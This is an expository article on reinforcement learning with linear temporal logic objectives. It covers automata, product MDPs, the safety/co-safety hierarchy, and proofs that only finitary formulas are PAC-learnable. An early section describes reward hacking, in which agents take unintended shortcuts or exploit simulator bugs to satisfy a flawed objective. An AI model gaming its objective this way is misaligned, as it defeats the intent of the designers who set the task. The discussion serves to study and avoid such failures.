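# Limits on Learning Temporal Logic Objectives, and the Samples They Need

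## Background: environments, temporal logic and learning guarantees

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating how a system should behave over time. Computer scientists took it up in the late 1970s to verify programs, and roboticists now use it to write down tasks. Consider a small robot on one floor of a building, with a staircase it could fall down and a dock where it recharges. Its owner might want three things:

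- G ¬stairs: always avoid the stairs.
- F dock: eventually reach the dock.
- G F dock: reach the dock again and again, forever.

Here *stairs* and *dock* are atomic propositions, statements that are true or false at each moment, and ¬ means "not". Formulas like these are common in mobile robotics. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) extracted 245 task descriptions from the robotics literature and reduced them to 22 patterns. The three formulas above are their "global avoidance", "visit" and "patrolling" patterns. With the catalogue, they could reproduce 1,154 of the 1,251 formal specifications they tried.

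If the owner knows exactly how the floor behaves, computing the best behaviour for such a formula is routine. The problem is harder when the robot must learn by trial and error, because the formulas concern infinite stretches of time and the trials are finite. The formula and the robot's prior knowledge determine how many trials are enough, and whether any number fixed in advance can be enough.

### Why designers want formulas in place of rewards

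*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error from feedback. Its usual objective is a reward, a number for each state, summed over time. Each step of delay shrinks the reward by a discount factor γ below 1. A designer has to choose the numbers. *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives* (Yang, 2025) gives the example of a robot on a grid that should reach a flag without stepping in water, where each move has a 0.1 probability of slipping. The designer sets a reward for the flag and a penalty for each step in water. If the penalty is too small, the robot walks through the water because that route is shorter. If it is too large, the robot never leaves its first tile, because only standing still avoids all risk of slipping. Yang calculated the probability of reaching the flag dry for a range of penalties. It peaks for penalties between roughly 0.5 and 4 and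 is close to zero at both ends of the range, and the good penalties shift when γ changes from 0.8 to 0.9. To pick the right penalty, the designer would have to know how slippery the floor is, which the robot has yet to learn. The formula F goal ∧ G ¬water (∧ means "and") states the same task with no number to tune.

The wading robot is a case of *reward hacking*, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) counts it among three recurring failures of reward design, along with redundant reward terms and weights that don't reflect the designer's preferences. Reward hacking comes in two overlapping kinds, and a formula helps only with the first, in which the reward itself is flawed. In the second, the reward is reasonable but the training environment has bugs or omissions that let the agent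 bypass the task. If the simulator lets the robot drive through walls, or the stairs sensor is faulty, G ¬stairs is as vulnerable to hacking as any reward would be.

A formula can also fail to capture what its writer intended. Menghi and colleagues consider the requirement "visit the kitchen and then the office", which an expert might well write as F (kitchen ∧ F office). A robot that enters the office first, then the kitchen, then the office again satisfies this formula. Adding the clause (¬office) U kitchen rules this out by requiring the robot to stay out of the office until it has been in the kitchen. The owner's third formula, G F dock, also has a gap, because a robot that drives to the dock and parks there for good satisfies it. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* that most users lack the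 expertise to write such formulas at all. Their automatic translator, small enough to run on the robot's own hardware, produced a correct formula for about 80% of the 678 English instructions in one benchmark. LTL therefore removes the tuning problem, but the designer must still write a formula that matches the intent.

### Environments, policies and runs

The standard model of an uncertain environment is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, an initial state s₀ and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

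A toy version of the robot's floor has three states: hall, dock and stairs. In the hall, the robot chooses between two routes to the dock. On the short route, it reaches the dock with probability 0.9 and falls down the stairs with probability 0.1. If it falls, it stays at the bottom forever. The long route is safe, but with probability 0.5 a stuck door leaves the robot in the hall. From the dock, the robot always drives back to the hall, so it cannot stay parked there.

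A *run* is an infinite sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … in which every step has positive probability. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and it may depend on the whole history of states and actions. A policy that depends only on the current state is *Markovian*, and a Markovian policy that makes no random choices is *positional*. Under a fixed policy, the environment becomes a Markov chain, a purely random process that gives each set of runs a probability.

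The formula mentions propositions and the MDP has states, so something must connect them. A *labelling function* L assigns to each state the set of atomic propositions that hold there. On the toy floor L(dock) = {dock}, L(stairs) = {stairs}, and L(hall) is empty. Applying L to the states of a run turns it into an infinite sequence of labels, a *word*, and the formula is true or false of that word. The *satisfaction probability* of a policy π for a formula φ is then

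V(π) = Pr( L(s₀) L(s₁) L(s₂) … ⊨ φ ),

where ⊨ means "satisfies" and the probability is over the runs that π produces. The learner tries to maximise this number. The optimal value V* is the highest value that policies can reach or approach, and a policy is ε-optimal if its value is at least V* − ε.

If the robot always takes the short route, it satisfies F dock with probability 0.9, because only the first trip matters. It satisfies G F dock with probability 0, because each trip carries an independent 0.1 risk of a fall. The chance of surviving fifty trips is about 0.5%, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is 0. G ¬stairs has probability 0 for the same reason. If the robot always takes the long route, all three formulas hold with probability 1, because the door may stick many times in a row but the probability that it sticks forever is 0.

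Every run counts as either a success or a failure. A robot that falls on its first trip and one that falls after ten years of service both violate G ¬stairs, so both count equally as failures in the satisfaction probability.

### The operators

LTL formulas combine atomic propositions with the connectives "not", "and" and "or" and four temporal operators. Some authors write ○, ◇ and □ for X, F and G.

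| Formula | In words | Holds at step t when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X φ | next φ | φ holds at step t + 1 |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ holds at some step j ≥ t |
| G φ | always φ | φ holds at every step j ≥ t |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ holds at some step j ≥ t, and φ holds at every step from t up to j − 1 |

A word satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, since φ always holds exactly when its negation never does. If ψ never holds, φ U ψ is false, even if φ holds at every step.

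The order of nested operators changes a formula's meaning. G F dock requires that every step be followed by a later visit to the dock, so the robot must visit infinitely many times. F G dock requires that from some step onwards the robot is at the dock at every step. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use these operators to specify three textbook control problems: G *up* for balancing a pole on a cart, F *goal* for driving an underpowered car up a hill, and F G *up* for swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there.

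None of these formulas is *finitary*. An LTL formula is finitary if its truth on any run is settled within a fixed number of steps. For instance, a ∧ X a ("a holds now and at the next step") is settled after two steps.

### From formula to automaton to product

An algorithm cannot inspect an infinite word, so it needs a finite device, such as a *Büchi automaton*, to track progress on the task. The automaton has a finite set of states, including one initial state and some accepting states. It reads a word one label at a time, changing state as it goes, and accepts the word if it passes through accepting states infinitely often. Standard software can translate every LTL formula into an equivalent Büchi automaton. Some Büchi automata have no equivalent LTL formula, because LTL can express only some of the *omega-regular* objectives, which are all the objectives that Büchi automata can recognise.

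Two states are enough for an automaton that recognises G F dock. The initial state is *waiting* and the accepting state is *docked*. From either state, the automaton moves to docked if the label it reads contains *dock*, and to waiting otherwise. It therefore enters docked infinitely often exactly when the robot is at the dock infinitely often. If the automaton instead stayed in docked forever after first reaching it, it would recognise F dock.

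The *product MDP* runs the environment and the automaton side by side. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. When the robot takes action a in s, the environment moves to s′ with its usual probability P(s, a, s′), and the automaton reads the label of s and moves to its own next state. For the toy floor and the two-state automaton there are six pairs, of which the robot can reach four:

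| Product state | After the short route | After the long route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (hall, waiting) | (dock, waiting) 0.9; (stairs, waiting) 0.1 | (dock, waiting) 0.5; (hall, waiting) 0.5 |
| (dock, waiting) | (hall, docked) 1, whatever the action | (hall, docked) 1, whatever the action |
| (hall, docked) | (dock, waiting) 0.9; (stairs, waiting) 0.1 | (dock, waiting) 0.5; (hall, waiting) 0.5 |
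| (stairs, waiting) | (stairs, waiting) 1, whatever the action | (stairs, waiting) 1, whatever the action |

Of these four, only (hall, docked) is accepting. In this state, the robot has just come back from the dock. The run satisfies G F dock exactly when it visits (hall, docked) infinitely often, a condition that refers only to states.

A learner can build the product without knowing the transition probabilities. As *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) notes, it can update the automaton alongside the real environment and record both states. The learner knows the automaton completely, so it is uncertain only about P. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), most existing methods for learning LTL objectives work in a product of this kind.

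The two-state automaton is deterministic, meaning that each label leads to exactly one next state, but some formulas have no deterministic Büchi automaton. The standard example is F G *up*. A Büchi automaton for this formula has to jump at some moment from "the pendulum may still fall" to "from now on it stays up", and no finite part of the word is enough to identify the right moment. A common remedy is the *limit-deterministic* Büchi automaton, which *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) equips with optional jumps that consume no label. In the product, each jump becomes an extra action for the agent to choose. These extra actions are harmless only if the automaton is "good for MDPs", meaning that the optimal satisfaction probability is the same in the product as in the original environment. Deterministic automata always have this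 property. Another remedy is to keep the automaton deterministic and use a richer acceptance condition than Büchi's, such as the Rabin or parity condition.

### Why the best policy may need memory

For discounted rewards some optimal policy looks only at the current state. Yang and colleagues point out that this fails for LTL in general. Suppose the staircase is gone and the robot's corridor connects a kitchen and a dock. From the corridor it can go to either, and from either it must come back. The task is to enter the kitchen exactly once:

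F kitchen ∧ G (kitchen → X G ¬kitchen).

A Markovian policy enters the kitchen from the corridor with some fixed probability p. If p = 0, the robot never enters the kitchen. If p > 0, it enters infinitely often with probability 1, because it returns to the corridor infinitely often. Every Markovian policy therefore satisfies the objective with probability 0, while a policy that stores one bit, recording whether the robot has been in the kitchen, satisfies it with probability 1.

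The automaton supplies this bit. An automaton for the kitchen task has one state for "not yet", one for "once" and one for "too often", and a policy on the product can send the robot to the kitchen from (corridor, not yet) and to the dock from (corridor, once). This policy is positional on the product, but in the original environment it depends on history, with the automaton as its memory. Perez and colleagues rely on the fact that for Büchi, Rabin and parity conditions, the product always has an optimal policy that is positional. An optimal policy therefore needs only finite memory, no larger than a suitable automaton for the formula. In the patrolling example, the automaton only records whether the robot was at the dock one step ago. This doesn't help in choosing a route, and the optimal policy (take the long route) needs no memory.

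### Where runs end up

Whether a run satisfies G F dock depends on its long-term behavior, and a finite environment limits what that behavior can be. An *end component* is a set of states, together with some of the actions available in them, such that these actions never lead out of the set and let the robot reach every state in the set from every other. Some policy can therefore stay in the set forever while still moving around all of it.

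The toy floor has two end components. One is the stairs alone. The other is the hall and the dock, with the long route as the permitted action in the hall. If the short route were also permitted, the hall and the dock would no longer form an end component, because that action can lead to the stairs.

Under a fixed policy, the corresponding notion is the *bottom strongly connected component*, a set of states of the Markov chain that the run cannot leave and within which every state is reachable from every other. The only such set is {hall, dock} under the long-route policy and {stairs} under the short-route policy, because under the latter a fall is always possible from the hall and the dock. A run in a finite Markov chain enters one of these sets with probability 1 and then visits every state in it infinitely often. For policies with arbitrary memory, *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent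 Reachability and Safety Games* (2012) cites the matching theorem that, with probability 1, the states a run visits infinitely often form an end component.

In the product, this determines the value of the formula. Under a Büchi condition, an end component is accepting if it contains an accepting state. A robot in an accepting end component can keep visiting all of its states forever and so satisfy the formula with probability 1, while a run that settles in a component with no accepting state fails. The optimal satisfaction probability is therefore the highest probability of *reaching* an accepting end component, a reduction that *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) explains in detail. On the toy floor, the robot starts in an accepting end component, so the optimum for G F dock is 1. If the owner locks the long route, the stairs are the only end component left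 and the optimum drops to 0, although F dock can still hold with probability 0.9.

Whether an end component is accepting depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are, as *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) recalls. *Of Cores* (2019) uses a simplified model of a flight in which hazardous bit flips occur with probability 10⁻¹⁰. If the risk on the short route were 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 0.1, the short-route policy would still satisfy G F dock with probability 0, but if the risk were exactly zero, that probability would be 1. No realistic number of test drives could distinguish a floor with a 10⁻¹⁰ risk from one with no risk.

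### Three kinds of access to the environment

How hard it is to find a good policy depends on how the learner may consult P.

The learner has the most information in the *known probabilities* case, where it is given the full table of P. It can then compute an optimal policy on the product in time polynomial in the product's size, and Perez and colleagues note that this holds for Büchi, Rabin and parity conditions. The learner needs no samples, because an algorithm can find the accepting end components from the graph of possible transitions and then solve a linear program for the probability of reaching them. *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes* (2011) takes the same approach for a harder class of objectives.

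With a *generative model*, the learner can choose any state and action and receive a next state drawn at random from P, but it does not see the probabilities themselves. A simulator that can start from any configuration gives this kind of access. The owner could place a simulated robot in the hall and test the short route a thousand times without first driving it there.

A *simulator with reset* is more restrictive. The learner starts in s₀, chooses actions, and must continue from whatever state it reaches, except that it can return to s₀ at any time. A physical robot can learn this way if someone carries it back upstairs. Yang argues that general objectives require the reset because their value depends on runs from the initial state. Without a reset, a robot at the bottom of the stairs would learn nothing more about the hall.

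A learner with a generative model can imitate one that has only resets by requesting the transitions the other would have experienced. So any algorithm that needs only resets also works with a generative model, and any task that is impossible with a generative model is also impossible with resets. Yang and colleagues therefore prove their negative result for generative models, the stronger kind of access, and their positive result for resets, the weaker kind.

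### The PAC guarantee

Since the samples are random, a learner can be unlucky, and no algorithm can be certain of finding a near-optimal policy. The usual standard is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The user picks an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The algorithm draws N transitions and outputs a policy π, and it must achieve

Pr( V(π) ≥ V* − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

V(π) is the probability that the finished policy satisfies the formula when the robot runs it, while the outer probability is over the randomness in collecting samples during learning. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a training session should have at least a 99% chance of producing a policy whose satisfaction probability is within five percentage points of the best possible.

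The strength of the definition lies in what N may depend on. A formula is *PAC-learnable* if there is a bound

N ≤ C(1/ε, 1/δ, |S|, |A|)

that is valid for every environment with |S| states and |A| actions and for every labelling function. The function C may contain constants that depend on the formula. It may not depend on the transition probabilities, nor on quantities derived from them, such as the smallest nonzero probability or the time a run takes to settle into its inescapable set. Yang's reason for this is that the arguments of C should be the quantities a learner has at the outset, and the probabilities are precisely what it lacks. Yang, Littman and Carbin also required C to be a polynomial. Yang's later thesis drops this and accepts any finite bound, so that failing the test means that no number of samples fixed in advance is enough, however large.

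The same principle explains why the definition looks less strict for rewards. A sample bound for discounted rewards may also depend on the range of the rewards and on 1/(1 − γ), the effective number of future steps that count. The designer chose both, so the learner knows them. Researchers knew well before anyone examined LTL that no PAC guarantee exists for the long-run average of undiscounted rewards without further assumptions about the environment.

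An alternative to a PAC guarantee is a bound on an algorithm's *regret*, its total shortfall from the optimal policy over all the episodes it spends learning. But with a PAC guarantee, the owner knows when to stop testing the robot and start trusting it. On the toy floor, |S| = 3 and |A| = 2, and the owner would have to fix N before the first test drive. The same N would have to work whether the short route causes a fall once in ten trips or once in ten billion. Yang and colleagues proved that a bound of this kind exists for finitary formulas and no others, so none of the owner's three original formulas has one.

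## Which formulas can be decided after finitely many steps

F dock becomes permanently true once the robot reaches its dock, and G ¬stairs becomes permanently false once it falls down the stairs. But a robot that has wandered the hall for a million steps may still do either, so both formulas remain undecided. No finite part of a run can decide G F dock. According to *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024), Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck classified temporal properties by such differences in 1985, and Manna and Pnueli later worked out the classification in detail. The smallest class in their hierarchy contains the finitary formulas, which are exactly the PAC-learnable ones.

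### The hierarchy of temporal properties

A *prefix* of an infinite word is a finite beginning of it. Apart from the finitary class and the two classes of combinations, each class in the hierarchy comes from choosing a set L of finite words and asking how many prefixes of the infinite word belong to L.

| Class | A word satisfies the formula when | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finitary | its first H labels pass some test, for a fixed H | ¬stairs ∧ X ¬stairs |
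| Safety | every prefix is in L | G ¬stairs |
| Co-safety | some prefix is in L | F dock |
| Obligation | a Boolean combination of safety and co-safety conditions holds | F dock ∧ G ¬stairs |
| Recurrence | infinitely many prefixes are in L | G F dock |
| Persistence | all but finitely many prefixes are in L | F G dock |
| Reactivity | a Boolean combination of recurrence and persistence conditions holds | G F dock ∧ F G ¬stairs |

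The same L can define formulas in several classes. For example, L could be the set of finite words whose last label includes *dock*. Then F dock holds when some prefix is in L, meaning the robot has visited the dock, and G dock holds when every prefix is in L, meaning the robot is always there. G F dock holds when infinitely many prefixes are in L, and F G dock holds when all but finitely many are.

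Finitary formulas belong to both the safety and co-safety classes, which are contained in the obligation class. Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) recall in *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* that the obligation class is exactly the intersection of the recurrence and persistence classes. *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) cites the theorem that every LTL formula is equivalent to a reactivity formula.

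A formula's class depends on which words satisfy it, and its operators are only a guide. The formula F dock ∧ (dock ∨ X dock) contains an "eventually", but it is equivalent to dock ∨ X dock, so it is finitary. But a formula whose only temporal operator is X is always finitary, and one that uses only X, F and U, with negation applied only to propositions, is always co-safety. Small changes of wording can also move a task between classes. The formula (¬stairs) U dock requires the robot to avoid the stairs until it reaches the dock. Once it has done so, the formula is satisfied whatever happens next, so it is co-safety. F dock ∧ G ¬stairs also forbids the stairs after the robot reaches the dock, so it is an obligation formula.

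### Why finitary is the overlap of safety and co-safety

A formula is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of every run determine whether the run satisfies it. Such a formula is both co-safety and safety, because H steps are enough to confirm that a run satisfies it or to show that a run violates it.

The converse is less obvious. If a formula is both, then every satisfying word has a *good prefix*, one that makes the formula true however the word continues, and every violating word has a *bad prefix*, one that makes it false however the word continues. But the lengths of these prefixes might have no upper bound across words, in which case no single H would work for all of them.

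A standard argument about trees rules this out. A prefix is open if it is neither good nor bad. Shortening an open prefix leaves it open, so the open prefixes form a tree with the empty word at its root. Each prefix has finitely many one-step extensions, because finitely many propositions give finitely many labels. If there were open prefixes of every length, the tree would be infinite, and by Kőnig's lemma it would have an infinite branch. That branch would be an infinite word with no good or bad prefix. But the word either satisfies the formula or violates it, so it must have a good prefix or a bad one. Therefore, there is some length H beyond which no prefix is open.

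*Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) states the same equivalence in topological terms. Safety properties are the closed sets of words, co-safety properties are the open sets, and bounded properties are the sets that are both closed and open. Carelli and colleagues add that the bounded properties are exactly those that can be written with X as the only temporal operator.

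### Uncommittable words

To prove that learning fails for every formula outside the overlap, Yang and colleagues needed a concrete witness that a formula is not finitary. Their witness is an *uncommittable word*. It starts with a finite word w_a and then repeats a finite word w_b forever. Suppose this infinite word satisfies the formula. It is uncommittable if there are finite words w_c and w_d such that

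w_a, then w_b repeated i times, then w_c, then w_d repeated forever

violates the formula for every number i. A violating word is uncommittable if a switch of this kind satisfies the formula for every i.

The word in which a never holds violates F a ("eventually a"), but after any number of its steps, a single step with a would make the formula true. Similarly, the word in which a always holds satisfies G a ("always a"), but a single later step without a would make the formula false. No finite prefix of either word is therefore enough to decide the formula. A finitary formula has no uncommittable word, because once the repetitions of w_b fill the first H steps, no continuation can change whether the formula holds.

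Every non-finitary formula has one. The proof uses the cycles of a deterministic Rabin automaton for the formula, which exists for every LTL formula. The automaton's acceptance condition is a list of pairs, each with a forbidden set and a required set of states. The automaton accepts a word if, for at least one pair, it visits the forbidden set only finitely often and the required set infinitely often. A cycle is accepting if repeating it forever meets this condition, and rejecting otherwise.

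Yang and colleagues show that if a formula is not co-safety, its automaton can get from the initial state to some accepting cycle and go on from there to a rejecting one. Suppose this were impossible. If no accepting cycle is reachable, the formula is false of every word, so it is finitary and hence co-safety, a contradiction. If accepting cycles are reachable but none leads to a rejecting cycle, then once the automaton enters an accepting cycle, every cycle it can reach afterwards is also accepting, so the word is certain to satisfy the formula. A word that never takes the automaton into an accepting cycle violates it. The formula is then true exactly when some prefix leads to an accepting cycle, which again makes it co-safety.

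The labels along these paths form the uncommittable word. The path from the initial state to the accepting cycle gives w_a, the accepting cycle gives w_b, the path from there to the rejecting cycle gives w_c, and the rejecting cycle gives w_d. Each trip round the accepting cycle returns the automaton to the same state, so it can switch to the rejecting cycle after i trips, for every i. The same argument with "accepting" and "rejecting" exchanged proves that a formula outside the safety class has a violating uncommittable word. A non-finitary formula lies outside at least one of the two classes, so it has at least one uncommittable word.

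The two-state automaton for G F dock has a rejecting loop at *waiting* and an accepting loop at *docked*. It can move from either state to the other, so G F dock has uncommittable words of both kinds. The automaton for F dock stays in *docked* forever once it gets there, so only its rejecting loop leads to another state. The automaton for a finitary formula has no cycles except at its terminal states, where the verdict is final. Yang and colleagues use uncommittable words to build environments in which no fixed number of samples is enough.

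### Deadlines

"Stay off the stairs for 100 steps" is finitary, with H = 100. In plain LTL it is a conjunction of 100 terms, ¬stairs ∧ X ¬stairs ∧ X X ¬stairs and so on. Languages such as Bounded LTL express these tasks compactly, and Yang and colleagues note that each Bounded LTL formula is equivalent to a finitary LTL formula. "Reach the dock within 100 moves" is also finitary. It is a disjunction of 100 terms, and a robot that misses the deadline has definitely failed.

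A designer who has no deadline to specify is left with F dock. This formula differs from one with a generous deadline even if any useful robot would dock within some reasonable time, because a formula has the same class regardless of the environment, which determines whether a given deadline is generous.

A deadline makes the task learnable, but it can also change which policy is best. Suppose the stuck door on the long route opens with probability q at each attempt. For every q above zero, a robot that keeps trying the door satisfies F dock with probability 1. With q = 0.5, it also almost always meets a deadline of 100 moves. With q = 10⁻⁶, its chance of meeting that deadline is about 0.0001, and the best policy for the deadline formula is to try the door 99 times and then take the short route on the last move. That policy meets the deadline about 90% of the time and sends the robot down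 the stairs about 10% of the time. To give the robot that keeps trying the door a 95% chance, the designer would need a deadline of about 3/q moves, or three million, but the designer doesn't know q before learning starts.

### Logic on finite traces

*LTL on finite traces* (LTLf) uses the syntax of LTL but interprets formulas over finite words. For each formula, an ordinary finite automaton can recognise the words that satisfy it. Aminof and colleagues credit this with making synthesis tools, which compute strategies from specifications, far more scalable. Because every trace is finite, LTLf may seem to avoid the infinite horizon.

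In general, no fixed number of steps is enough to decide an LTLf formula, because the trace can be any length. A learner's run goes on until something stops it, and the usual convention is that the robot succeeds as soon as some prefix of its run satisfies the formula. Aminof and colleagues point out that this is a guarantee property, Manna and Pnueli's name for a co-safety property. Under this convention, F dock means the same in LTLf as in LTL, and a trace satisfies it whether it reaches the dock after ten steps or ten billion. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, likewise treat LTLf goals as reachability goals, where the learner tries to reach a target state with no time limit. They recall that these goals are not PAC-learnable when the transition probabilities are completely unknown.

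Some LTLf formulas, such as X dock, are already finitary. If the designer fixes the trace length at H, the rest become finitary too. Yang and colleagues classify one earlier task language for reinforcement learning as finitary because its formulas apply to finite words and its definition of the environment includes a fixed horizon.

The "some prefix" convention also handles avoidance badly. If the robot starts in the hall, the one-label prefix already satisfies G ¬stairs, so the robot succeeds before moving. Aminof and colleagues' extension, LTLf+, lets the designer require that every prefix satisfy the formula, or infinitely many prefixes, or all but finitely many. These options reproduce the classes of the hierarchy, and LTLf+ can express exactly what LTL can. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) proves the same equivalence for the obligation class alone. *Solving MDPs with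 LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (De Giacomo, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the extended logic to MDPs with known probabilities. It builds a good-for-MDPs automaton from simple finite automata, then solves the product in the usual way. This makes the automaton easier to build, but an objective that is not finitary in LTL is not finitary in LTLf+ either.

### Learning a finitary formula

The positive half of Yang and colleagues' theorem is that every finitary formula is PAC-learnable. They prove it by turning the formula into a reward. They first compile the formula into a deterministic finite automaton with an accepting terminal state, and let H be the longest distance from the initial state to a terminal state. They then form the product of the automaton and the environment, and give a reward of 1 at the step where the automaton first enters the accepting state and 0 at every other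 step. A run's total reward is 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not, so a policy's expected total reward equals its satisfaction probability. No reward can arrive after step H, so maximising the satisfaction probability is a reward problem with a known finite horizon, for which PAC algorithms already exist.

A finite horizon limits the effect of estimation errors. Suppose a learner uses a generative model to estimate the next-state distribution for every state and action, so that the probability of any set of next states is off by at most η. The error in an outcome's probability grows by at most η per step, so it is at most Hη for any formula decided within H steps. If η ≤ ε/(2H), the best policy in the estimated model is within ε of the best policy in the real environment. With m states and k actions, this takes m²kH²/ε² samples, up to constants and logarithms. This bound does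 not depend on the transition probabilities. Missing a failure that has probability 10⁻¹⁰ per step does little harm over H steps, because the total risk is at most H × 10⁻¹⁰, but over infinitely many steps the risk can add up to certainty.

For a learner that has only resets, Yang and colleagues use ORLC, an algorithm by Dann and colleagues from 2019. If the product has n states, it needs about

nkH³/ε² + n²kH⁴/ε

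transitions, multiplied by log(1/δ) and smaller logarithmic factors. Here n is m times the number of automaton states, which in the worst case is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Many formulas are far from the worst case. An automaton for "stay off the stairs for 100 steps" only has to count, and 102 states are enough. Even so, the bound climbs steeply. On the toy floor with ε = 0.05, it is of the order of 5 × 10⁸ transitions for 10 steps and 4 × 10¹⁴ for 100 steps, because a longer horizon also needs a larger counter.

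Later work has improved on ORLC. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) achieves nkH⁴/ε² transitions and shows that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. That worst case is harder than the product for a finitary formula, because the transition probabilities can change from step to step and each step can give a reward of up to 1. In the product, the probabilities stay the same and the total reward is at most 1. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this easier setting and shows that about nk/ε² + n⁸k³/ε episodes are enough, regardless of H. As ε shrinks, the first term dominates, and it matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

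For a finitary formula, though, the bound still depends on H through n, because the longest path through the automaton repeats no state and the automaton therefore has at least H + 1 states. The n⁸ term is also enormous at any realistic ε. Zhou and colleagues list an earlier algorithm whose episode count grows with log H, and its bound for the 100-step task is far smaller. The table gives rough figures for that task on the toy floor, with ε = 0.05 and episodes of 100 steps.

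| Method | Transitions, up to constants and logarithms in n, k, ε and δ | 100 steps off the stairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct estimation with a generative model | m²kH²/ε² | 7 × 10⁷ |
| ORLC, as used by Yang and colleagues | nkH³/ε² + n²kH⁴/ε | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Zhang and colleagues | nkH⁴/ε² | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Earlier algorithm with log H | (nk/ε² + n²k/ε) H log H | 2 × 10⁹ |
| Zhou and colleagues | (nk/ε² + n⁸k³/ε) H | 10²⁴ |

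These figures are worst-case guarantees that omit constants, so they do not predict how long training would take. Direct estimation has the lowest figure partly because it has the stronger form of access and partly because it uses the learner's knowledge of the automaton. It estimates only the mk distributions of the real environment, while the other methods treat all n product states as unknown.

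## Why no algorithm can guarantee to learn an infinite-horizon objective

An environment with three states and two actions is enough to show why formulas outside the finitary class are not PAC-learnable. A rare event reveals which action is correct, and until it happens the learner can only guess. How long the learner has to wait depends on the event's probability, which is also unknown.

### Two floors that look alike

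A robot starts in a hall with a red door and a blue door. One door leads to its dock and the other to the stairs. Both doors stick, so each push opens the door with probability p and otherwise leaves the robot in the hall. Once the robot has gone through a door, it stays where it is forever. The owner's formula is F dock, and there are two possible floors:

| Action in the hall | Floor 1 | Floor 2 |
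| --- | --- | --- |
| Push the red door | dock p; hall 1 − p | stairs p; hall 1 − p |
| Push the blue door | stairs p; hall 1 − p | dock p; hall 1 − p |

Yang and colleagues explain their result with this same pair of MDPs, under different names. On either floor, a robot that keeps pushing the correct door reaches the dock with probability 1, however small p is. The optimal value V* is therefore 1 on both floors.

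If ε is below ½, no policy is near-optimal on both floors, however much memory or randomness it uses. Until a door opens, the robot's history contains only failed pushes, and each push succeeds with probability p whichever door it is. So the policy produces the same pushes with the same probabilities on both floors. Let x be the probability that the red door is the one that opens. Then the policy's value is x on floor 1 and 1 − x on floor 2. These values add up to 1, so they cannot both be above ½.

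### The lower bound

Suppose a learner draws N samples from a generative model. Only pushes in the hall can help it tell the two floors apart, because at the dock and the stairs the robot stays put on both. The probability that no door opens in any of the N samples is at least (1 − p)^N, with equality if the learner takes every sample in the hall.

If no door has opened, the data have the same distribution on both floors, and so does the policy that the learner outputs. That policy can be ε-optimal on floor 1 or on floor 2 but not on both. The two success probabilities, given that no door has opened, therefore add up to at most 1, and one of them is at most ½. On the corresponding floor, the learner fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N. A PAC guarantee requires this to be at most δ, so (1 − p)^N ≤ 2δ. Taking logarithms, which are negative here when δ is below ½, gives

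N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For small p this is about ln(1/(2δ))/p, so the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/p.

| p | Samples needed for δ = 0.1 | Samples needed for δ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 16 | 38 |
| 0.01 | 161 | 390 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 | 3,911 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 million | 3.9 million |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 16 billion | 39 billion |

Each entry is finite, but no single bound covers every p, because the bound must be fixed before p is chosen. Both floors have three states and two actions whatever p is, so a bound of the form C(1/ε, 1/δ, |S|, |A|) gives the same number of samples for every p. Suppose that number is a million for δ = 0.1. If p = 10⁻⁸, there is only a 1% chance that a door opens during training, and the learner fails on one of the floors with probability at least 49%, well above the 10% that δ allows. Any larger number fails in the same way for a small enough p, so no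 finite bound of this form works, whether or not it is polynomial.

The formula does not depend on the tolerance ε. A learner needs as many samples to come within 0.49 of the optimum as to come within 0.01, because a policy for this pair is either on the right side of ½ or on the wrong one. The bound is tight for this pair, because a learner that pushes the red door N times, and picks a floor at random if the door stays shut, fails with probability exactly ½(1 − p)^N. The two-door problem is therefore quite easy for any particular p, and has no solution only when one N has to cover every p.

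A deadline removes the difficulty. With 100 moves and p = 10⁻⁶, even the best policy succeeds with probability only about 0.0001, so choosing the wrong door reduces the probability of success by at most that much. With F dock, the robot can wait as long as it takes for the door to open, so choosing the wrong door reduces that probability from 1 to 0, however small p is.

### Why a generative model does not help

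With a generative model, the learner can put the robot back in the hall any number of times, even after it has gone down the stairs. But the learner chooses only the state and the action. The environment draws the next state, and no action opens a door with probability greater than p. A simulator that could force a door open would help, but the owner would already have to know what lies behind each door to build one.

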